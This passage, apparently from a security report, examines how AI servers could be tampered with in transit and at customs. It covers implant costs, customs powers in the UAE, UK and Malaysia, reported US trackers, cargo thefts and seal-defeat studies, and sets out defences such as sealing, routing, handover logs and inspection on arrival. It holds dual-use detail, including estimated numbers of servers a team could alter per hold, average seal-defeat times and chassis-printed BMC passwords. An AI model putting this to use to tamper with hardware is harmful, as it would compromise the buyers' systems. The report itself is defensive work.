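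Supermicro prints that password on a sticker on the chassis, so anyone who opens the crate can photograph it. An inspector would find no altered part, but changing the password would defeat the attack. Moore found passwords for HPE's controllers in photographs of labels from resale listings.

DPUs and network cards have vulnerabilities too. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) rates a set of flaws in Nvidia's BlueField and ConnectX products as high impact.

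By comparison, Huang's estimates for a chip implant range from tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the cost of finding the crate, opening it and returning it to transit on schedule. An intelligence service can also reuse a remote exploit against many targets, but it has to intercept and modify each server individually.

A remote attacker can sometimes get the same persistence as an interceptor. A flaw that the GPU cloud company CoreWeave reported to Supermicro could let someone with administrator access permanently compromise a BMC. *Signed and Dangerous* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) presents ways to defeat the checks meant to keep altered firmware off Supermicro BMCs. An added chip can last longer. It survives firmware updates and doesn't depend on a software flaw that the manufacturer might patch before the attacker gets in.

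The chip's disadvantage is that somebody may find it. A remote exploit can leave logs, network records and altered firmware, but an attacker can erase or explain these away more easily than a part that should not be on the board. An investigator can photograph an implant and take it apart, as the NSA did with those the Soviets had hidden in typewriters. Altering firmware in transit is a compromise between a remote exploit and an added chip. It costs little and adds nothing to the board, though disturbed packaging or a firmware check could reveal it.

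### When a state would bother with interdiction

A state that can reach a BMC or DPU over a network would usually have little reason to open a crate. Interdiction makes more sense when the target's network is closed or well defended, when the access has to last for years, and when the state knows which crate to open. It is also easier for a state whose officials already have lawful custody of the shipment, because they don't have to divert it.

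But the isolation that makes interdiction attractive also makes it hard for an implant to send data out. It might have to wait for a maintenance connection or use a hidden radio, which would need a receiver close enough to pick up a weak signal from inside a metal case. The Soviet typewriter implants sent 32 bits in each burst, and a radio could send a 256-bit key in eight bursts of that size. Sending a terabyte of model weights would take 250 billion bursts, so a spy who wanted the model would need another way to get it out of the building.

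## How exposed a shipment is at host-country customs

No public case shows that anyone altered an AI server for espionage while customs held it. The closest precedent is the bugged typewriters found in Project GUNMAN, which Soviet technicians probably altered while Soviet customs had them. But customs clearance is the stage when a foreign government can lawfully take custody of a server and open it, sometimes without the owner there. A shipment's exposure depends on what the host state knows in advance, how long it holds the machines and whether it has a reason to tamper with them.

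### From the manifest to release

If a company flies 72 GPU servers to a data center abroad, the host state learns about them before they land. Under Malaysia's *Customs Act 1967*, an aircraft's pilot or agent must normally file a manifest at least two hours before arrival. For ships, the period is 24 hours. The manifest lists each package's contents and destination, and names the shipper and the consignee (the intended recipient).

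The importer or its customs broker also files a declaration, usually with an invoice and a packing list. These documents tend to give the model, quantity and value, and often the serial numbers. In Dubai, each importer has a customs code tied to its business license, according to Dubai Customs' *Customs Policies Booklet*. Officials can therefore probably link a new shipment to the importer's earlier ones.

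Customs services then choose which shipments to check, generally using a mix of risk rules, random selection and tips, and they rarely explain a particular choice. If an intelligence service asked customs to stop a shipment, the importer would probably see the same "held" message as for a random check.

| Step | What the host state learns | Can the owner or its agent be there? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance manifest and declaration | Shipper, consignee, contents, quantity, and usually the model | No meeting to attend; the carrier and the broker file the documents |
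| Risk selection | Nothing new, but officials decide which crates to stop | No |
| Document check | Value, origin, permits, often serial numbers and the delivery address | The broker answers questions |
| Scan | Number of machines and their rough layout, with the packaging closed | Usually not |
| Physical examination | Exact model, installed cards, anything printed on the chassis | Normally required in the UAE; UK and Malaysian examination powers don't require it |
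| Release | Who collects the crates, and when | Yes |

Even an honest examination can reveal something sensitive, such as the BMC password on a Supermicro chassis.

A two-hour warning is too short to prepare an implant for a particular server. However, the host state may have known about the project for years, since a large data center needs land, power and permits. It may also have cleared earlier deliveries of the same model. The delivery address identifies the building, but not which cluster a server will join or what the server will run.

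### Powers to open, detain and sample

The UAE, the UK and Malaysia all host data centers for foreign companies. Their customs officers can examine ordinary imports without first suspecting an offense, but the rules on the owner's presence differ.

The UAE applies the *Common Customs Law* shared by the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Article 54 allows examination only in the presence of the owner or a representative. Article 55 makes two exceptions. If customs suspects prohibited goods and the owner doesn't come at the notified time, officers can open the packages. They can also inspect goods before notifying the owner "when necessary", a phrase the article doesn't define. The director general can appoint a committee for such an inspection, and the article calls for a report of the findings but doesn't give the owner a right to see it.

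Section 159 of the UK's *Customs and Excise Management Act 1979* lets an officer open or unpack any container of imported goods and search anything inside. The customs authority chooses where the examination takes place. The section doesn't require the owner to be present or the officer to record opening the container, though other rules or internal practice may. The owner normally has to unpack the goods or pay for the unpacking, which gives the owner's agent a reason to attend. If an officer unpacks them, the authority pays, and the agent may not be involved.

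Section 68 of Malaysia's customs act lets a senior customs officer order the opening of any package in a customs, licensed or approved warehouse "at any time", without the owner present. The officer may then have the package sealed or marked but doesn't have to, so a crate without a customs seal may still have been opened by customs. A new customs seal would offer an innocent explanation for the manufacturer's broken tape, even if someone had tampered with the hardware.

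Detention can last much longer than an examination. Malaysian officers may detain goods if they doubt whether duty is payable, or for "any other reason". The officer must report the detention to a superior at once, and the superior must settle the question of duty "without undue delay", but section 69 doesn't specify a number of days. Goods that aren't perishable or flammable can normally stay in a customs warehouse for a month, and customs can extend that by up to six months.

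Tapsell's *A Practical Guide to Challenging Seizures* (2024) notes that the UK act often uses the phrase "liable to forfeiture" for goods that customs may seize or detain, but does not define it. One example is dutiable goods that someone unloads from an aircraft without paying the duty. A mistake in the paperwork could therefore turn a short check into a long hold.

All three countries also let customs take or test samples. HMRC's *Relevant Law*, a guidance page from the UK tax and customs authority, lists this power under section 160 of the UK act. The Malaysian act has a similar provision. In the UAE, Article 56 lets customs send goods to specialized agencies to verify their type and specifications. It doesn't exclude a network card or a complete server, though lawmakers probably had food, fuel and chemicals in mind. Sampling would give tamperers good cover, because the machine would go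 to a laboratory with the right tools and come back with official paperwork. A buyer can limit this risk by keeping any sampled machine out of the cluster.

The owner would have little recourse if hardware were tampered with at customs. Malaysia's government isn't liable for loss or damage in customs custody unless its staff caused it by willful neglect or default. Under the GCC law, if packages entered a warehouse in apparently good condition and later came under suspicion, the warehouse operator is responsible for any "shortage or switching". That could cover a swapped network card, but it might not cover an added chip, since nothing would be missing. A record of each crate's condition on arrival would help with either claim. The GCC law also lets owners check their goods before submitting the declaration, and an importer could photograph the seals then.

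Free zones, areas where goods can enter without the usual duties and procedures, offer only partial protection from customs examination. Customs in the GCC states can still inspect a free zone for prohibited goods and examine cargo when it suspects smuggling. The UK's power to examine goods also covers free zones. The GCC law sets no limit on how long goods may stay in a free zone, so a company that uses one to avoid a routine examination may leave its servers in storage for longer.

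Diplomatic bags have much stronger protection. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) forbids the host state to open or detain one, and a bag can be as large as a crate. But the bag belongs to a state's mission and may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, so a company can't use one to ship servers to a commercial data center. An embassy's other shipments don't get this protection. The GCC law, for example, exempts diplomatic imports from duty but still requires a customs declaration for duty-free goods.

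### AI servers in official hands

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only shipments that were under investigation and that they saw as at high risk of diversion to China. Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers, usually hidden in the packaging, in shipments from Dell and Supermicro. The fullest version of the report is The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

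Two of these people described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers.

Dell said it wasn't aware of a US government initiative to place trackers in its shipments. Supermicro declined to comment on any tracking by the authorities. Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," and AMD didn't reply. These answers are compatible with the report, because the authorities could have added the trackers without telling the companies.

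The people in the supply chain didn't know who had installed the trackers, or where. They may have been installed through interdiction or at the factory. The trackers were reportedly meant to show where a server went, not to read what it processed. If the sources are right, someone working for the exporting state, rather than the host state, got inside finished AI servers before they reached the buyer.

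The trackers were not especially hard to find. Some were about the size of a smartphone. According to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), smugglers had begun to routinely check Dell and Supermicro shipments for them.

Malaysia has openly seized AI servers. On 5 June 2026, its customs officers found 72 of them in a free-zone warehouse at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026) reports that the paperwork listed them as "computer components" and that the shippers planned to send them on to another Asian country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that this would have required a permit.

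On 15 October officers found 30 more servers, worth RM49.5 million (about $12 million), in the airport's free zone. The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that officials suspected the same network and had linked at least five cases to it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the type of chip and the intended recipient were still unknown.

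These reports show that customs can take control of dozens of AI servers at once and keep them for an investigation. Nothing in the reports suggests that officials altered the servers, but if the authorities return or sell the machines, the next owner should treat them as untrusted.

Honest importers may also have their shipments opened, because officers who have found smuggled GPUs under vague descriptions have good reason to check other crates of electronics. They may also look inside the machines. Malay Mail reports that in June the same customs office found vape cartridges, suspected of containing methamphetamine, hidden inside computer casings. If an officer has opened a server's case, the reason may therefore be a search for contraband rather than espionage.

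In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China accused the US chipmaker Nvidia of building location tracking and kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely) into its products. Nvidia's head of security, David Reber Jr., rejected the accusations, according to heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*. The article also mentions a draft US law that would have required manufacturers to track AI accelerators. The draft law makes the idea of tracking plausible, but it is not evidence that Nvidia had already done it.

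A feature built into the chip would count as factory insertion rather than interdiction, but a state that suspects one has a legitimate reason to take servers apart at the border. The owner can't easily tell whether inspectors are looking for a back door or installing an implant, especially if they work out of sight.

Some chips now go through US testing before they reach China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets exporters seek case-by-case approval for the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Exporters must certify, among other things, that an independent US laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The bureau still presumes it will refuse a license for the same chips sent to China from any other country, so a chip made in Taiwan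 would have to pass through the United States to qualify for case-by-case review.

The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch to confirm technical capabilities such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the tests verify "performance and security", but the rule's summary refers only to performance specifications. A passed test doesn't prove that the chips are free of implants.

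The test adds a stop in the United States, where people unknown to the Chinese buyer handle some of the chips. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered chips there. The license application must also describe the receiving site's physical security, so the exporting state may know more about the destination than the host state's customs officers do.

### How many servers a team could alter

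No published figures show how quickly a team could alter AI servers in a customs warehouse, but a rough estimate is possible. If *k* teams work at the same time, the number of servers they can finish is

$$N = k \left\lfloor \frac{H - s}{h} \right\rfloor$$

where *H* is the number of working hours in the hold, *s* is the time spent moving crates to and from the work area, and *h* is the time each team needs per server. The brackets mean rounding down, because a half-finished server is no use to the attacker.

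The results below depend on these assumptions:

- Six technicians work in three teams of two, because a GPU server is too heavy for one person to lift safely.
- Moving the crates takes one hour per hold in total.
- A two-hour hold gives two working hours. A two-day hold gives 20, because the same crew works ten hours a day.
- The technicians already have parts or firmware prepared for this exact model.
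- Each server takes half an hour if the team only swaps a part it can reach from outside, such as a power supply. It takes two hours to open the case and change a card or firmware, and eight hours to add a chip to a board and test it. These times include unpacking and repacking.

The only historical benchmark is Crypto Museum's estimate that the complete job on a Moscow typewriter took under an hour. The two-hour figure is a guess that allows for a heavier machine with more to disconnect.

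| Work on each server | Servers altered in a two-hour hold | Servers altered in a two-day hold | Working hours needed for the first server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap an outside part | 6 | 114 | 1.5 |
| Change a card or firmware inside | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Add a chip to a board | 0 | 6 | 9 |

A two-day hold on a consignment of 72 servers would be long enough to swap an external part on every server, change something inside just over a third of them, or add a chip to six.

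The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If the work inside the case took one hour instead of two, the teams could alter three servers in a two-hour hold and 57 in a two-day hold. If the work still took two hours but relief crews kept all three teams going around the clock, they could alter 69 in two days. Complete racks would take longer, since a full one can weigh more than a tonne and the technicians might have to pull out each server separately.

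The least certain assumption is that the technicians are ready for the exact model. If they had never seen it, they could easily spend the two days studying it. A host state that had cleared the same model before could have bought one and practiced. The buyer can make such preparation harder by keeping the exact configuration out of public announcements, but customs may still require an accurate description of the goods.

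An attacker may need to alter only one server if it connects to a network they want to reach. The last column of the table is therefore more useful to a buyer than the totals. A 20-minute question about an invoice doesn't leave enough time to work inside a server. If a crate spends half a day out of sight of the owner's agent, someone could have done so, and the buyer should examine the machines more carefully on arrival.

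A shipment may be exposed for longer than the official customs hold. A crate that clears customs in an hour may already have spent two nights in a bonded warehouse, where officials can also access it. The buyer should count all the time between landing and release.

### Would a host state do it?

The host state has the legal authority to hold the shipment, and its normal customs procedures would hide much of an intelligence service's work. Customs officials can see the consignee's name in the documents, choose the crates and explain the delay as a routine check. If the GUNMAN investigators were right that the KGB installed its bugs at customs, at least one state has used this advantage.

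The operation may not need the host government's approval. The Sun Malaysia's *MACC busts KLIA vape smuggling syndicate, 14 arrested, RM8m tax loss* reports that six customs officers were suspected of colluding with smugglers at the airport's cargo center. Colluding with smugglers is very different from installing implants, but a foreign intelligence service could also bribe an officer for a few hours' access to a crate, and the host government might never find out.

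A host state also has good reasons not to tamper with the servers. Countries that want foreign data centers need to be seen as reliable, and one proven implant could drive away customers. The host state could also lose its supply of chips if it needs US export licenses. Both risks are smaller if nobody can establish where the tampering happened.

Sealed racks and tight delivery schedules make tampering harder. If the buyer writes off a rack evenly over five years, then at Dimerco's average price of nearly $4 million it loses about $2,200 in value each day it stands idle, or $220,000 a day for a hundred racks. The buyer will want to know why customs is still holding them, so a long delay could attract attention that an intelligence service wants to avoid. But the cost of delay may also lead the buyer to install the racks on the day of release without examining them.

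The host state also can't be sure that an altered server will end up anywhere useful. The owner might use it for routine work, keep it as a spare or move it to another country. This matters less when the whole consignment is going to one known AI cluster.

The host state has easier ways to reach the hardware than through customs, which is the strongest reason to doubt that customs is the main danger. It can order a local operator to give it access, or recruit someone who already works in the building. In colocation centers, where several companies rent space in the same building, short-term local contractors often swap servers during maintenance, according to an article excerpted by Drudge Retort. A contractor who already knows which rack matters can wait until the machine is running and doesn't have to guess which hardware to target, as a customs team would.

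The host state is unlikely to tamper with most buyers' hardware at customs, and very unlikely to alter a whole consignment. The risk is higher for a company that runs a closed cluster with only its own staff and gives the local operator no access, because the customs hold is then one of the few times when the host state can physically handle the machines.

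## Packing, routing and escorting a shipment

A buyer has the most control over a server before it leaves the integrator, when people the buyer trusts can still open it and record what is inside. The NSA's 1984 shipment to the US embassy in Moscow is the best-documented example of using that time. The agency suspected the Soviets had bugged the embassy's equipment (it found the typewriter bugs two months later), so it packed the replacements as if someone would try to open them. The table lists the precautions Maneki describes, next to what a company could do.

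| Step | What the NSA did in 1984 | What a company can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record each machine | X-rayed every item and took it apart | Photograph every server inside; X-ray a few | Technicians' time |
| Seal the machine | Coated components with a material that would reveal tampering | Seal the case, screws and removable parts | A few dollars per seal, plus training |
| Seal the packaging | Used bags that the Soviets could not copy, and staples and seals with microscopic marks | Use numbered seals and photographed random patterns | Minutes per crate at each end |
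| Choose the route | Used a military flight and a guarded warehouse | Book direct flights and guarded storage | Higher freight charges |
| Hide the end user | Sent the equipment in spring, when the embassy usually had large deliveries | Use neutral labels; draw from a reseller's stock | Extra storage and paperwork |
| Escort and monitor | Sent two couriers; put light sensors in the trailers | Hire escorts; add light and location sensors | Wages, travel and equipment |
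| Log every handover | Recorded the dates when trailer doors opened | Record names, times, seal numbers and photographs | Minutes per handover |

NSA staff stapled burlap around the crates to mark them as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs would not inspect. A company can't use that protection, and customs officers can lawfully break its seals, so its agent needs replacement seals and a record of when the officers opened each crate.

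To the best of the NSA's knowledge, the Soviets didn't interfere with any of the equipment on the way in or out. Nobody can tell whether they tried, or which precautions mattered.

### Recording and sealing each machine

NSA staff spent two months preparing the shipment in four trailers on the agency's grounds. In the first trailer they tested every machine, because they would have no time for repairs in Moscow. In the second they X-rayed each item, took it apart and filed any oddities in a library of standards. When a machine later came back for a periodic check, inspectors could compare it with its earlier record. Staff used the third trailer for "special procedures", which Maneki doesn't explain, and the fourth for storage.

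A record of the original hardware lets an inspector recognize a part that was added later, though it doesn't stop tampering. It also prevents false alarms, because an inspector who has only an inaccurate diagram, as the NSA did for some of the embassy's equipment, might mistake a harmless difference for an implant.

A company can photograph the boards, note the serial numbers of cards and power supplies, and weigh the closed machine. If this takes half an hour per server, a shipment of 72 would take 36 working hours. X-raying every server would cost much more, and large metal heat sinks would hide parts of the boards, so it makes sense to X-ray only a few. Taking every server apart is not worthwhile for most buyers because it risks damage and may void the warranty. These records should travel separately from the servers, since an interceptor who found them in the crate would know what the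 owner planned to check.

The NSA's conformal coating of the components would reveal later work on them. A buyer shouldn't try this on a finished GPU server, because a badly applied layer could trap heat or foul a connector, but a manufacturer might do it to order. Seals on the outside are easier, but they need to cover the removable parts at the back as well as the lid.

### How well seals work

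Tamper-evident seals have a poor record in tests. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1996), Johnston and Garcia described their study of 94 seal designs at Los Alamos National Laboratory, 28 of them adhesive tapes. They counted a seal as defeated if someone could reach what it protected without leaving signs that the normal inspection would detect. They defeated all 94 with simple tools, in an average of 4.3 minutes and a range of three seconds to just over two hours. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about one second to the time needed to defeat it.

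A later, larger set of tests gave even shorter times. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give these results for 244 designs:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |

If a team needs two hours to open a server and change a card, getting past three seals at the average of 1.4 minutes each would add only about four minutes, so a buyer can't count on seals to slow down an intelligence service. These figures are for skilled people who had studied the seals, and a curious warehouse worker would probably do worse. Roger Johnston led or took part in all of this work, so the two sets of results aren't independent.

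*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) argues that a seal's value depends on how people buy, store, attach, inspect and dispose of it, and that simple, cheap changes can make it much better at detecting tampering. For example, a company can lock up its unused seals, send the seal numbers separately from the crates, and teach inspectors what the likely attacks look like.

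Inspectors also need something definite to compare a package with. In a 2006 test that Johnston and Warner describe, a college student tampered with packages using simple methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than chance at identifying which ones had been tampered with. Asking a loading-dock worker whether a box looks untouched is therefore unlikely to help much, but the worker can much more easily check whether its seal matches a photograph of that seal.

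The NSA used bags that the Soviet Union couldn't make. A company can get a similar benefit from a random pattern. It could cover the case screws with glitter varnish and photograph the result, which would be very hard to reproduce even with the same varnish. One of Johnston and Warner's designs works on a similar principle, using beads in a box and a blink comparator, a device that switches between two images so that anything that has moved appears to jump. They call the design cheap and difficult to defeat, but they are judging their own invention.

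Another proposal is the "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret when the sender closes the crate and erases it when anyone opens the crate. With an ordinary seal, an intruder can hide the signs of tampering or fit a fresh seal before anyone inspects it, but they can't restore an erased secret they never knew. The parts for one version cost about $6. The drawbacks include battery life, false alarms and the work of managing the secrets.

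Good protection fails if people don't know how to use it. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist visited the USS Mount Whitney and asked the custodian of its secret cipher keys where he stored them. The keys had arrived in a tamper-proof canister inside plastic bags. He showed her the bags and said they were great for storing fish bait. He had also been taking all the keys out of the canister at once, instead of only the one he needed that day, so the canister no longer protected them. The chemist admitted that the NSA had not trained him. In 1989, the agency set up a branch to train its customers.

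### The route

The NSA planned the route to avoid leaving the equipment unattended. The Armed Forces Courier Service took it to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, where the regular crane wasn't working and the flight was due to leave in three hours. The NSA rented another crane because it didn't want to store the equipment at Dover. Two couriers with security clearances then flew with it to Frankfurt. The embassy in Moscow had no room for 10 tons at once, so US personnel guarded the equipment in a Frankfurt warehouse, and it went on to Moscow in stages on Lufthansa.

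The equipment was harder to control once it was inside the embassy. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets switched off the power to the elevator, officially for maintenance, and staff had to carry most of the equipment by hand. Some of it stayed in the attic overnight, where an NSA employee fitted alarms and sensors and ran the wires down to the Marine guards. A data center buyer has the same problem if the crates arrive before the racks are ready, and a locked room with the buyer's own alarm is a cheap solution.

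A theft in Reno, Nevada, in July 2025 shows the risk of a shipment arriving after hours. According to HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist*, a trailer carrying about $15 million of electronics reached a trucking company's lot when nobody was there. The lot had no fence or guards. Thieves hitched the trailer to their own truck and drove away, and a manager discovered the loss the next morning. An interceptor could have used the same night to tamper with the cargo and left the trailer in place.

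A company can avoid most such gaps by choosing a direct flight that lands on a working day and preparing the customs papers in advance. It will have fewer flights to choose from and may pay more, but it can avoid days of waiting. If an overnight stop is unavoidable, the company should pay for guarded storage.

### Hiding the buyer

After the leaked photographs showed NSA staff opening Cisco boxes, Cisco began shipping equipment for its most sensitive customers to unrelated addresses. Its security chief, John Stewart, said in The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) that an agency that didn't know where a router was going would have to "target all of them". He added that some customers collect their hardware from a distributor in person, and that some risk always remains.

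A decoy address works against an interceptor who picks out crates by the name or address on the label, but not against one who can read the seller's order records. Readers of Schneier's post on the scheme raised this objection and pointed out that a ton of network hardware would look odd at an ordinary address. An agency could also open every suitable crate going to the area, though this would cost more and carry a greater risk of discovery.

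Drawing machines at random from a reseller's stock achieves something similar without a false address. If the stock contains $M$ identical servers, an interceptor has altered $k$ of them and the buyer takes $n$, the chance of receiving at least one altered server is

$$P = 1 - \binom{M-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

Suppose the buyer takes eight servers from a stock of 400. The earlier estimate for a customs hold implies that a prepared team could add a chip to six servers in two days, giving an 11% chance that at least one altered server reaches this buyer. If the team instead changed a card or firmware, it could alter 27 servers, and the chance would be 43%. If the eight servers had traveled alone under the buyer's name, the team could have changed a card or firmware in all of them. Buying from a larger stock gives no protection if the interceptor waits until the buyer's eight servers leave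 the warehouse.

These methods help much less against the host state, which gets the consignee's name from the shipping documents. Giving customs a false name or description could lead to seizure, as with the mislabeled servers in Malaysia. Where local law allows, a reseller or logistics firm can act as the importer, which keeps the data center company's name off some documents. But customs can ask for the delivery address, and a US export license may require the buyer to identify the site.

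A decoy is therefore most useful against the exporting state, a state where the shipment changes planes, or a dishonest warehouse worker. For a shipment to a known data center, the company should assume the host state knows whose servers they are. The company can still withhold which cluster each server will join, preferably by deciding only after delivery.

### Escorts and trackers

Recent thefts of data center equipment in the United States show how escorts and trackers can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which relays an NBC News investigation, puts the losses at more than $100 million since June 2026.

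IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes two of these cases. A trailer carrying $13 million of server equipment was going to Fayetteville, Georgia, when a car hit the vehicle escorting it. The escorts, who included off-duty police officers, had to stop, and the trailer continued on and disappeared. A $10 million load of rack components going from California to Texas vanished in much the same way. An app was tracking the second load, but investigators found that someone had apparently spoofed its coordinates.

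These may be the two escort attacks that WIRED reported in August. The investigator Gerardo Pachuca is a source for both accounts, but WIRED said that both loads were going to Southern California. Counting four separate attacks would risk counting the same two twice.

*How cargo thieves are stealing millions*, a Washington Post article by Frankel, describes another theft, this one without a collision, in which a fake driver agreed to let the shipper track his phone. The signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso. The trailer turned up days later near Los Angeles without its load of 40 AI server racks and 108,230 memory modules, valued at $31 million. The racks were therefore worth at most $775,000 each on average, so they were probably not fully equipped with the latest GPUs.

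Thieves often break into the online accounts of freight brokers and carriers to read manifests and schedules. The cargo-monitoring firm Overhaul found deception, such as false carrier identities or forged paperwork, in 92% of thefts of high-value technology. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* reports this figure along with a total of more than $150 million in stolen AI equipment this year. It also quotes Overhaul saying that losses above $30 million now happen weekly. These two dollar figures conflict, because five such thefts would already reach $150 million. FreightWaves' *Cargo thieves are following the AI boom* reports that AI equipment is still a small part of all cargo theft.

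Escorts can deter a robbery, but they don't help much if the driver is involved. The most useful check takes a few minutes before the truck leaves. The shipper should call the carrier on a number it already had, confirm the driver's name and the license plate, and release the load only to someone who has a code sent separately. If the shipper also pays for an escort, it should use two vehicles, so one can stay with the truck if somebody hits the other.

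Trackers are useful if the driver doesn't control them. Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that in June, police near Chicago found a stolen trailer of copper wire, whose license plates had been changed, because its built-in tracker was still transmitting. A second tracker from a different supplier, hidden in the cargo, makes it harder to fake the shipment's location.

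Johnston and Warner suggest that a sensor should regularly send a short "all OK" code whose correct value only the owner can predict. The owner treats a missing or wrong code as an alarm. This makes it harder to impersonate the sensor or silence it unnoticed. A real tracker can still report the wrong place if it receives false satellite signals, so the owner also needs another source of location, such as nearby cell towers.

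The NSA's light sensors recorded the dates on which a trailer's door opened, so they could reveal that someone had opened it even if the trailer was where it should be. A modern logger inside each crate could record the minute, and Johnston and Warner list suitable sensors for under $10. A truck that arrives two hours late with a good excuse may not worry anyone. By the earlier estimates for a customs team, two hours would be enough to swap an outside part on a server, so the buyer should examine the machines more closely after such a delay, even if the seals are intact.

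### The handover log

Each time the shipment changes hands, the person releasing it and the person receiving it should both sign a log. The entry should include the time, the place, both names, how each person proved their identity, the seal numbers, and a photograph of every seal. FreightWaves similarly recommends authenticated pickups and a record of who verified whom, when and how.

A handover log narrows down where tampering could have happened, though it doesn't prevent it. It also makes tampering a personal risk for a dishonest employee. Keeping the log adds perhaps ten minutes per handover, or less than two hours for a journey with ten handovers. The buyer should keep the log for as long as it uses the machines, which the State Department failed to do with its typewriter records.

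### Air courier or ordinary freight

Ordinary air freight may wait unattended, whereas an air courier travels with the shipment and watches every transfer that the airport and customs allow them to see. An idle rack loses $2,200 in value a day, so if using a courier brings ten racks into service three days sooner, the buyer saves $66,000, before counting any gain in security.

The security gain depends on how much unattended time the courier removes. Suppose ordinary freight leaves 72 servers in warehouses for three days, while a courier cuts this to four hours at customs. The earlier formula for a prepared team gives these upper limits:

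| Work on each server | Three days unattended | Four hours unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Change a card or firmware inside | 42 servers | 3 servers |
| Add a chip to a board | 9 servers | None |

A courier is easiest to justify for a few machines going into a closed cluster. For hundreds of racks that will do routine work, guarded storage and quick customs clearance probably give better value.

### Assembled racks or parts

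A company can ship complete racks or have them assembled at the data center. The comparison below covers ten racks and assumes 35 separately boxed units per rack, five minutes to check the seals on each package, and Overhaul's price of roughly $3 million per rack.

| | Ten assembled racks | The same equipment as parts |
|---|---|---|
| Packages to seal and log | 10 | 350 |
| Time for one check of all the seals | 50 minutes | 29 hours |
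| Average value per package | $3 million | $86,000 |

Complete racks are much easier to track, and the integrator can test them in the configuration they will run in. But five minutes is optimistic for a rack, because its servers and power supplies need their own seals inside the crate. An interceptor who opens the crate can also reach many machines at once, and losing one truck could cost the buyer $30 million or more.

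Parts can travel in several shipments, and staff can decide at random which unit goes into which rack. They can also look inside each server before installing it. But many more boxes need custody records, and the people who assemble the racks have hours of access to open machines. If those people are local contractors whom the buyer barely knows, shipping parts could increase the risk of tampering instead of reducing it.

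Shipping parts is better for a small, sensitive cluster if the buyer's own staff will build it. For most large deployments, shipping complete racks is safer because the buyer can realistically check ten crates at every handover, but not 350 boxes.

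## Inspecting machines on arrival

The records a buyer makes before shipping are useful only if someone checks the arriving machines against them before connecting the machines to a network. The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* encourages US departments that run national security systems to test computers before accepting them. The tests rely on a security chip in each machine and on certificates from the manufacturer. These electronic checks may not reveal a doctored cable or an added wire soldered to the board, so the machines also need a physical inspection.

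### The receiving procedure

An inspection should work from the outside in, because opening a crate destroys the evidence on its seals. The table gives a workable order.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it would miss | Reference data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Nothing by itself, but it keeps an altered machine away from other systems | Everything | A list of the crates due |
| Seal check | A broken, replaced or disturbed seal | Skilled opening; factory insertion | Numbers and photographs of every seal |
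| Identity check | A missing, extra or wrongly numbered machine | A moved label or a copied serial number | Serial numbers of the machine and its main parts |
| Weighing | Missing parts, a crude replica, a heavier or lighter card | An added chip; a swapped card of the same model; altered firmware | The weight of each closed machine before shipping |
| Photographs of the open machine | Extra cables, cards and visible chips | Anything under a heat sink or inside a component; altered firmware | Photographs from the final test |
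| Comparison with a reference unit | Differences that the earlier photographs didn't cover | A change present in both machines | A clean machine of the same revision, from another source |
| X-ray of selected boards | Parts hidden beneath or inside other parts | Altered firmware; most changes inside a chip | X-rays of the same board from the same angle |
| Teardown | Most physical changes to boards and plug-in parts | Altered firmware; changes inside a chip | The parts list and the board's design files |

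Quarantine requires a locked room with no data connection. The machines should stay unplugged at first so that the baseboard management controller (BMC) can't start. When staff switch a server on, they can connect it to an isolated network and record everything it sends.

Weighing is quick, but it detects only large changes. An eight-GPU server can weigh more than 100 kilograms, so adding a chip that weighs less than a gram would increase the total by less than 0.001%.

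A reference unit is the hardest item to obtain. *Parasitic Circus* (2024), a paper on checking circuit boards, points out that a trustworthy assembly plant would have to make it. A buyer can approximate one by purchasing a machine of the same model through an unrelated reseller, preferably in another country. Comparing the two machines can reveal changes made only to the buyer's shipment, but not changes the factory made to the whole product line, because both machines would have them.

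The reference unit also has to be the same revision, since manufacturers change suppliers and move parts between production runs. The buyer needs the manufacturer's list of these changes to explain innocent differences. A summary of a NIST event on hardware supply chains concludes that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone. Buyers can most easily get parts lists, X-rays and change notices by requiring them in the purchase contract.

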